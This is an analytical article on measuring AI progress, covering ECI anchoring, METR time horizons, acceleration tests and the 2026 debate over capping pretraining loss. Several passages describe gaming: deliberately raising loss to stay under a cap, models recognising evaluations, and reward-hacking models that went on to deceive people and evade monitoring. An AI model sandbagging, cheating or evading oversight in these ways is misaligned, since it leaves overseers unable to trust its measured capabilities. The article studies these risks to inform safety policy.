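The most direct link between two generations of models is a test that both have taken. This works only if the test measures the same thing in both, and leaked items break that assumption. Suppose the only shared test has a slope of 0.1 on the ECI scale, and a leak raises the newer models' scores from 60% to 70%. Their estimated capability rises by 4.4 points. The newer tests that these models took also seem 4.4 points harder than they are, because the same scores on them now come from models that look more capable. Later models that take only the newer tests then get the extra 4.4 points too, even if they never saw a leaked item.

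A model from 2023 would score close to zero on the hardest tests of 2026, so comparing the two years requires a chain of links through several generations. If the chain has four links, each with an independent error of one point, its total error is about two points.

Fixed anchors, such as Epoch AI's values of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, stop the scale from shifting or stretching between fits. But they rely on the fit to measure the distance between the two models accurately, and any error grows for models far from the anchors. Claude Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues, which is 44 points above the lower anchor. A one-point error in the distance between the anchors therefore becomes 2.2 points for Fable 5.2. Epoch AI may change the anchors later.

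The choice of anchors can't create a false acceleration, however. Changing the anchors multiplies the rate of progress by the same number in every period, so a rate that has doubled under one pair of anchors has doubled under any other pair.

Epoch also refits all the old and new data together. This uses every available score, but it assumes that the tests keep the same relative difficulty for every generation of models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, make that assumption doubtful. If they do much better on maths tests than earlier models of similar overall capability did, no single difficulty for those tests is right for both groups. One check is to fit models released before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, separately from those released later. A benchmark whose relative difficulty differs between the two fits is a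 poor choice for putting both groups on the same scale.

Refitting changes published values as well. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of 144.3 in one published fit and 147.1 in a later table from Epoch AI, though some of the difference may come from new results for o3. The 2.8-point difference equals more than two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, so comparing one model's value from an old table with another's from a new one can mislead.

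A publisher can instead freeze each version of a summary and give the next one a new version number, as Artificial Analysis does. Old values then never change, but readers can compare models only within a version. Measuring a trend across two versions requires running some models on both, which may no longer be possible once developers have withdrawn them.

### METR's change of tasks

METR faced these problems when it revised its time-horizon measurements. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also changed the description or estimated human time of another 53 tasks and switched to different software for running the tests. It remeasured 14 of its 33 models, leaving out others because they were no longer available, needed too much adaptation or had been far behind the leading models when they came out.

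These are the 50% horizons, in minutes, for some of the models:

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon went from 26 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 to 61 times, though neither model had changed. Among models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the estimated growth from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that comparison reuses the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it gives little indication of how the new tasks would have affected the early years.

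To find out whether the tasks or the software had caused the changes, METR ran three models in all four combinations:

| Model | Original tasks, old software | Original tasks, new software | Revised tasks, old software | Revised tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Changing the software made almost no difference on the revised tasks. With the new software, switching to the revised tasks raised o3's horizon by about half and slightly lowered GPT-4o's. The individual figures have wide uncertainty intervals, but a pattern like this would make the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better overall.

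Kwa argued that errors in the human times barely affect the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by varying how the calculation uses the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. No one has tested whether METR gave the longest tasks to its fastest workers. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have grown faster than the published trend.

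The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty barely rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase in a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this flat stretch in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beyond it by early 2025. Some of the rapid growth between them may therefore come from the tasks rather than from improvement in the models. If horizons have kept doubling as fast since then, the underlying progress has sped up.

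### When the best models outgrow the tasks

The revised tasks were soon too easy as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026.

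The method of analysis can also change the measured trend when models are near the limit of a test. When METR corrected a fitting mistake, its estimated horizons fell more for recent models than for earlier ones.

In November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks and a second measure, MCI, alongside time horizon. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR had called results on the previous tasks unreliable, so the new figure depends on the added tasks. The change in doubling time from 131 days to 3.6 months (about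 110 days) doesn't show that progress has sped up, because METR changed the tasks at the same time.

The update also includes work that depends on judgment, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America. Adding such tasks to the old ones and fitting a single curve would probably lower the horizons, even though the models would be as good at software as before. Reporting the two kinds of work separately is safer, at least until enough models have done both.

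### Is the general factor shrinking?

Changes in the tests can also affect how many capabilities models seem to have. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examined whether the general factor has weakened, using scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Scores were available for 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. The comparison over time uses four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a coding test.

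| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the results to mean that the general factor peaked while developers mainly made models larger, then splintered when reasoning models arrived. The samples are too small to establish this, as Krakauer acknowledges. Even with random scores on four unrelated tests, the first component would account for about 72% of the variance among three models and roughly 60% among four. The shares in the first and last periods are therefore close to what chance would produce. The shares in the middle two periods are well above chance, but with only seven or eight models, they are too imprecise to show a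 real decline between them.

Krakauer also points to second eigenvalues above 1 in the first and last periods as a hint of two factors. The published values, 1.24 and 1.88, can't be right on the usual scale. Four standardised tests have a total variance of 4, and the first component leaves only 0.84 and 1.44 for all the other components combined. The software probably applied a sample-size correction that multiplies eigenvalues by n/(n − 1). Undoing it gives 0.83 and 1.41, so only the last period's value is still above 1, and it is based on four models.

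Even a reliable fall in the first component's share of the variance would not prove that models had become more specialised, because saturated tests can also lower it. Suppose all four tests measure exactly the same ability, and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. When models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the tests correlate at 0.96 and the first component accounts for 97% of the variance. If the tests saturate and that standard deviation shrinks to 2 points, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the share to 62.5%. The models still differ in only one ability, but the tests no longer measure it well. By late 2024 leading models scored close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, so saturation could have caused much of the fall.

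Missing data make this harder to resolve. The four periods contain only 22 of the 39 models, partly because few people run old tests on new models. Running a few dozen models from each period on harder tests, with enough repeats to estimate the noise, would answer the question far better than more analysis of the existing table.

### Detecting an acceleration

Many people who watch these indices want to know whether progress is speeding up, perhaps because AI systems have started to do AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests whether its capability scale could detect this. In simulations where the rate of progress doubled, the method found the change within two to three months, but false alarms averaged 38%. If a steady trend triggers an alarm 38% of the time, an alarm raises a prior 20% probability of acceleration to only about 40%, even if the method detects every real acceleration.

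The same method finds a break in the historical data in spring 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before it (roughly 8 points on the ECI scale) and 0.689 afterwards (roughly 16 points). Reasoning models are the obvious explanation. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best other models. But the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, several months after the estimated break. Fitting two straight lines to a few dozen models doesn't date a change precisely, so this mismatch isn't strong evidence against the explanation, but the date alone can't identify the cause.

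Changing the tests could also produce such a break. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a rise of 1 in a model's log-odds of success counts as 10 ECI points. Suppose models improve steadily while new tests with the same true slope gradually replace the old ones. If the fit puts the new tests' slope at 0.05, the same rise counts as 20 points, and the rate of progress seems to double as the new tests take over. This error is a real risk because the fit must at first estimate a new test's slope from a few models, most of which score close to zero.

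An evaluator who finds an acceleration can look for this problem in several ways:

1. Recalculate the trend using only tests that were in use before and after the break and that no model has saturated.
2. Refit without the newest tests, then without the oldest.
3. Plot the log-odds on each remaining test over time, and check whether most of them also bend.
4. Fit the trend again without the newest kind of model.

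The evidence that progress accelerated in 2026 is stronger than a single break in a trend line, but it still needs these checks. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5 would give about 168 in November 2026, so Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead. Epoch's switch to a Bayesian fit changed strong models' scores by only about one point on average, too little to explain the six-point gap unless the very best models' scores changed much more.

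METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress on the company's own version of the ECI had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused much of the gain but has no decisive evidence for this. Outsiders can't easily check the figure. *Epoch AI*, an online summary of Anthropic's index, says the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data. Few results connect the two sets, so the index's values are not directly comparable with those of the public ECI.

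The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to Mowshowitz, it was about 1.7 before METR included Anthropic's latest unreleased models. The increase may reflect real progress that the public hasn't seen yet. The line could also become steeper if earlier models are plotted by release date and the latest ones by the date they were ready inside the company. If models wait two months for release and scores rise 14 points a year, that change in dating alone would put the latest models more than two points above the old line.

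## Using a summary metric as a limit or a target

A developer whose sales depend on a score has a reason to raise it, and one who must stop training at a certain score has a reason to keep it down. Either can change the score without changing what the model can do. Correlations in a score table can't be used to predict this, because they reflect how developers behaved before the score mattered so much to them. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Anthropic replied that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit.

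### How a metric stops tracking capability

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To see why, write a model's score s as its capability c plus everything else that affects the score, e:

s = c + e

If c and e are unrelated, and have standard deviations of σ_c and σ_e across models, the correlation between score and capability is

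r = σ_c / √(σ_c² + σ_e²)

If capability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the error in the score has a standard deviation (σ_e) of 3, the correlation between score and capability is 0.96. Suppose the test and the spread of capability stay the same, but some developers start tuning their models for the test and others don't, so σ_e rises to 10. The correlation then drops to 0.71, and the share of pairs of models that the score ranks correctly falls from about 91% to 75%.

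Selective reporting has a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) before releasing Llama 4. Developers could then publish only their best result. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 Elo points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and replied that submitting more models gave no unfair advantage, since every developer was welcome to do it. That answers the complaint about unequal treatment, but scores can still be inflated. Fresh votes after release reduce inflation due to luck, but they don't help if the developer picked the variant whose style voters like best.

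A fitted index reduces the effect of tuning a model for one benchmark but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which leads the ECI to overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models may be wider than it looks. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1, tuning that raises a model's score from 50% to 70% adds 8.5 ECI points when only that benchmark is counted. The same tuning adds about 0.4 points to the index if the model has been scored on 20 similar benchmarks, and about two points if it has been scored on only four.

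When a metric is used as a limit instead of a target, developers have an incentive to score low. Private test items and independent runs can detect scores that are too high, but they don't show whether a model could have done better. Evaluators who enforce a limit therefore have to look for the strongest performance they can get from the model, which may require training it further.

### What pretraining loss measures

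In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a text that was not in the training data, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

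L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token, so loss and log-perplexity are the same number. If a model gives three successive tokens in a text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss is (0.22 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3 = 1.07 and its perplexity is 2.9. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens. The token with probability 0.1 accounts for 72% of the loss.

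The test requires text the model has never seen. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* call the company's internal codebase a very good choice because they know it isn't public. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, measuring it on internal code for models from GPT-3.5 on.

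### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published some of these measurements. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, from which the last two columns follow:

| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
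|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki's case is based on the view that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction. If so, loss can show that models are approaching new capabilities even if nobody has thought of a test for them. Loss also works no matter how much of the development AI systems do themselves.

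*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before answering. Further limits would follow. OpenAI has not said what the other measurements would be, and its staff said soon afterwards that they were not making a specific proposal. Because the proposal includes other measurements, objections to a limit on loss alone apply to a simpler plan than Pachocki's.

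Pachocki acknowledges four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- Loss is hard to compare between companies.
- It is detached from evaluations that anyone could act on.
- It leaves out advances made after or outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

Every text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and the meaning of every number in the table depends on where that floor is. For OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65.

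The second problem makes it hard to choose a limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki extrapolates the 0.68–0.70 range from recent progress and does not say which capabilities to expect in that range.

### Loss has been falling faster

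METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Loss would take 2.7 years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent one.

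This shows that OpenAI's base models have improved much faster at predicting its code, but their capability may not be growing seven times as fast, because a given drop in loss need not bring the same gain in capability each time. The published data also cover only 13 models over about four years, and few of those came after the break.

Loss also fell unevenly during the slower period. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than three years' worth of decline at 0.022 a year, and then barely changed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the average decline was between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, less than a third of the recent rate.

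That pattern fits an objection raised on the forum LessWrong. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep fall in loss reflects catching up and should slow once the backlog is used up. gw considers this the leading explanation, though not an established one, and thinks METR should have included it. A few more models would help test it, because loss would keep falling at roughly the recent rate if the acceleration were lasting.

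Part of the fall might also come from the choice of text. Critics including the philosopher Toby Ord have pointed out that developers now train more heavily on code, which could lower loss on code without a similar improvement elsewhere. Mowshowitz thinks the shape of the graph is unlikely to be a measurement artefact, but adds that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small. There is also some doubt about whether OpenAI corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. It made that change in 2024, when it introduced GPT-4o, so the change could distort the earlier trend but would not produce a break in 2026.

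Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why the trend in loss bends but the trends in the ECI and METR's own MCI do not. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a model taking a benchmark can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

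### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them:

1. Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning.
2. Developers can move the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation.
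3. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The first drawback has the clearest evidence. oaoage gives these figures from the reply, in which AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

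A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. The result doesn't depend on Anthropic's private index, since o3 was also about eight points ahead of GPT-4.5 on the public ECI in the fit described earlier.

Reasoning models arrived between GPT-4o and o3, so the 22-point gain between them may be unusually large. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate the usual gain. It fits an equation that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokens (R² = 0.90). For a given loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models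 gained 13.3 points a year, so their ECI would still rise at about 52% of that rate if loss stopped falling.

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that the result may not carry over to closed models. The estimate would also overstate the cap's effect if companies responded by moving staff and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because the 6.9 points come from a period when they had no such reason to move. Still, halving the rate would give safety researchers considerably more time. In Ivanov's data, code, web text and a mixed collection all led to about the same answer, which weakens the objection about code, at least for open-weight models.

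The same problem already affects the law. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that rules based on the scale of pretraining miss improvements from other sources, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

Kaplan's third drawback is that companies would scale up reinforcement learning instead, which, according to the reply, "may be a more dangerous path." In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, 极客慢生活 (2026) connects this with Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations their training had not covered. This is a good reason to worry about reinforcement learning, but companies are already scaling it up without a cap. The objection holds only if a cap would increase the risk by more than weaker base models would reduce it, and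 nobody has measured that.

### Loss per token and loss per byte

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses misleading to compare. Suppose model X has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes (in plain English text, a byte is one character). Model Y has a loss of 0.70 and its tokens average 3 bytes. Dividing by the length of a token gives:

- Model X: 0.80 / 4 = 0.20 per byte
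- Model Y: 0.70 / 3 = 0.233 per byte

X predicts the text better than Y, although Y has a lower loss per token. On a file of 12,000 bytes, X makes 3,000 predictions with a total loss of 2,400, or 0.8 per token, while Y makes 4,000 with a total loss of 2,800, or 0.7 per token. A limit that forbids losses below 0.75 per token would stop Y, the weaker model, and allow X. If Y's developer switched to 4-byte tokens and the model predicted text just as well as before, its loss would rise to 0.93 per token and the limit would allow it.

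Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, which is true for the difference in units. Davidmanheim still objects that rival companies shouldn't be the ones who have to explain why a rule needs correcting.

Loss per byte is comparable only on the same text, and each company measures it on its own code. Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. Slopes reported per token also depend on the size of the tokens. If two companies both improve by 0.02 per byte a year, one with 4-byte tokens will report a fall of 0.08 per token and one with 3-byte tokens a fall of 0.06. A ratio within one company, such as METR's figure of 7.1, avoids this problem as long as the tokens stay the same.

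Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. The third party would have to keep the text private, but developers would have a reason to avoid training on it. A model that has seen the text predicts it better and gets a lower loss, which would bring its developer closer to the limit. Companies that tune for a leaderboard have the opposite incentive, because seeing the test data improves their scores.

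### Staying within a limit without holding back

A company could also make its model's loss worse on purpose. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z can be extremely capable but still have infinite perplexity, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version might pass. Suppose one token makes up 0.5% of the test text, and a model would normally give it a probability of 0.5 wherever it appears. Training the model to give it one in a million instead adds

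0.005 × ln(0.5/0.000001) = 0.066

to the loss. That is enough to lift a model from 0.69 to about 0.76, from inside Pachocki's range to the level of a model that already exists. A little extra training later could undo the damage.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out anything the company has hidden. They also expect honest disputes about what counts as gaming, for instance if a company starts training models to predict several tokens at once. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely reducing the capabilities people care about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks loss is harder to game than most other plausible metrics.

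Even an honest company would keep improving its methods while the cap held. Larsen and colleagues call the unused improvements an overhang. Someone could steal them, or the company could apply them all at once when the limit is lifted. In the worst case, if a company did a year of research at the 2026 pace under a cap of 0.76, its next model would land near 0.60, skipping Pachocki's range. Part of the 2026 pace probably came from larger training runs, so the real jump might be smaller. Other ways of slowing down create overhangs too. For example, companies that agree to use less computing power for research can later return that computing power to research.

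Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, still support the proposal. They think it would be useful even as it stands if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though other plans would be better. They would much prefer it to also limit research on pretraining methods. In their view, the benefit of creating a real standard most likely outweighs the risk of crowding out other measures, since the standard could later cover the rest of training. But they also think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a cap on loss alone would not hold progress back for long.

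Stein-Perlman is more negative, and prefers caps on computing power or mandatory delays before deployment to any limit on what models can do.

### Four kinds of limit

Kaplan proposes combining several measures, which oaoage describes as covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others. An earlier set of measures, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

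The main options compare as follows:

| Basis for the limit | Coverage | Comparability between companies | Resistance to gaming | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Abilities from better prediction, even untested ones; nothing from later training | Poor on private text, good per byte on a shared text | Easy to raise on purpose, so it needs audits | During pretraining |
| Fitted index | All stages of training, but only in areas with benchmarks | Good if one evaluator runs the same tests | A model can fail deliberately, or its developer can test it badly | Mostly after training |
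| Domain thresholds | Known dangers, one at a time | Good with the same tests and settings | The same weakness, but evaluators can search harder in one domain | After training, or on partly trained versions |
| Several measures | Widest | Varies by measure | Harder to game all at once | The earliest measure can give a warning |

A limit based on a fitted index would have stopped o3 before GPT-4.5, as most people would want from a limit on capability. But the ECI changes slightly whenever Epoch refits it, so a rule would have to specify a frozen version. It would also have to specify what happens when a model's interval includes the limit. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro's interval runs from 159.0 to 164.9, so the model might be on either side of a limit of 160. Anthropic's AECI is as hard for outsiders to check as loss on a private codebase.

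Domain thresholds relate most directly to harm. A regulator learns more from a test of whether a model can break into a company's network than from a loss of 0.76. However, someone has to foresee the danger and build the test, and Pachocki expects new capabilities that perhaps nobody is testing for. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being evaluated, which would make any test less trustworthy.

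When a limit uses several measures, the rule for combining them matters as much as the choice of measures. Suppose each of three measures flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. Stopping a model when any measure flags it would catch 97% of the dangerous models, but also 27% of the harmless ones. Requiring all three flags would stop almost no harmless models, but would catch only 34% of the dangerous ones. Averaging the measures would let a good result on one offset an alarming result on another, which defeats the purpose of a limit. Real measures also tend to share mistakes, so stopping at any one flag would catch fewer than 97% of dangerous models.

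A sensible arrangement would use each measure when it becomes available. If the loss gets low enough during pretraining, a company could have to prepare stricter tests and bring in outside evaluators, but low loss alone wouldn't stop the run. Whether the company may continue would then depend on the results of tests after each later stage of training. This is compatible with both Pachocki's "other measurements" and Kaplan's combination, so the two companies' positions are closer than the argument over loss suggests.

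They differ more on who should do the checking. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI's proposal nor a later essay by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's reply includes evaluators embedded in the companies. Without an outside evaluator, each company would report the number used to decide whether it has to stop. An outside evaluator with access to the base model could measure loss per byte on a private text, check the training code for sabotage and run the later tests.
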